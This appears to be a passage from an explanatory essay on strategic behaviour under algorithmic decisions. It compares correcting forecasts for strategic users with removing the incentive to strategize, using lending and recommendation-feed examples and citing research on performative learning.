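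*Strategic Decision-Making in the Presence of Information Asymmetry* (Yu, Yang and Fan, 2022) shows how to learn a rule from old logs that record neither people's private characteristics nor their actions. The method uses the institution's own past decisions as instruments, which are outside influences that change what people do but are unrelated to their private characteristics. Quadrupling the logged data halves the gap between the learned rule and the best one. But the people in this model care only about their immediate reward, so the method doesn't cover a viewer who skips a clip to influence next week's feed.

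Many platforms retrain on whatever users do next. According to *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025), earlier methods for sequences of decisions do the same and reach only a stable rule, one that is best for the behaviour it has produced. Another rule might lead to better behaviour, but retraining wouldn't find it. *When Better Gets Worse* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI agents, describes a related problem in which an evaluation ranks candidates accurately but still leads to the wrong replacement, because introducing the replacement changes the conditions in which it operates.

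### Assumptions that fail most easily

The correction relies on the original features being sincere. If refused applicants share their recommendations online, later applicants can adapt before they first apply. The bank's record of $x_0$ would then contain features already adapted to the algorithm, as a log kept under a published rule does.

The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects both whether people change and how they turn out. Suppose the 717 applicants who move under the old rule repay 90 percent of the time, but the 238 who move only under the new one are under more strain and repay 60 percent of the time. Under the new rule, the bank would expect 90 percent of those who move to repay, but only about 83 percent would. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that strategic behaviour often breaks this assumption and leave the problem mostly to later work.

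Using a single number for cost sensitivity is another simplification, since one person may find it easy to pay off a debt but hard to raise her income, and another may find the reverse. The formula for an applicant's choice also assumes that if she changes nothing, she keeps her old 0.2 chance of approval, although she would still be refused. If applicants realised they would still be refused, about 92 percent would make a change under the old rule and 99 percent under the new one, with the same costs.

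### Correcting the data or removing the incentive

To correct its forecasts, a platform needs records of sincere behavior, a measure of how hard each change in behavior is, some randomness in its decisions and a model of people's choices. It has to update the model whenever people's ideas about the rule change, and an error in the model makes the forecasts wrong without any warning. This work improves only the forecasts, so the cat viewer would still skip clips she enjoys.

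If the platform instead lets her set the share of cat clips, her viewing becomes sincere for every later use of the data. The platform has to redesign its system and run a long test, with a notice to users, to find out whether people have stopped steering their recommendations, but it doesn't have to estimate how burdensome steering is for anyone.

A lender can't remove the incentive to strategize, because loans are scarce and applicants will always want them. It may not want to, either, if applicants respond by making real improvements such as paying off debt. Correcting the evaluation for strategic behavior makes sense here, and the lender already collects most of the records needed to do it.

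A feed gains more from removing the incentive to strategize, even if only partly. In the film example, the reweighted forecast for the filter is off by 0.34 clicks per recommendation when half the users are strategic and by 0.03 when 5 percent are. An error of 0.03 would still lead the platform to reject the filter, which benefits naive users by only 0.02, but it would rarely change the decision on an algorithm that makes a larger difference.
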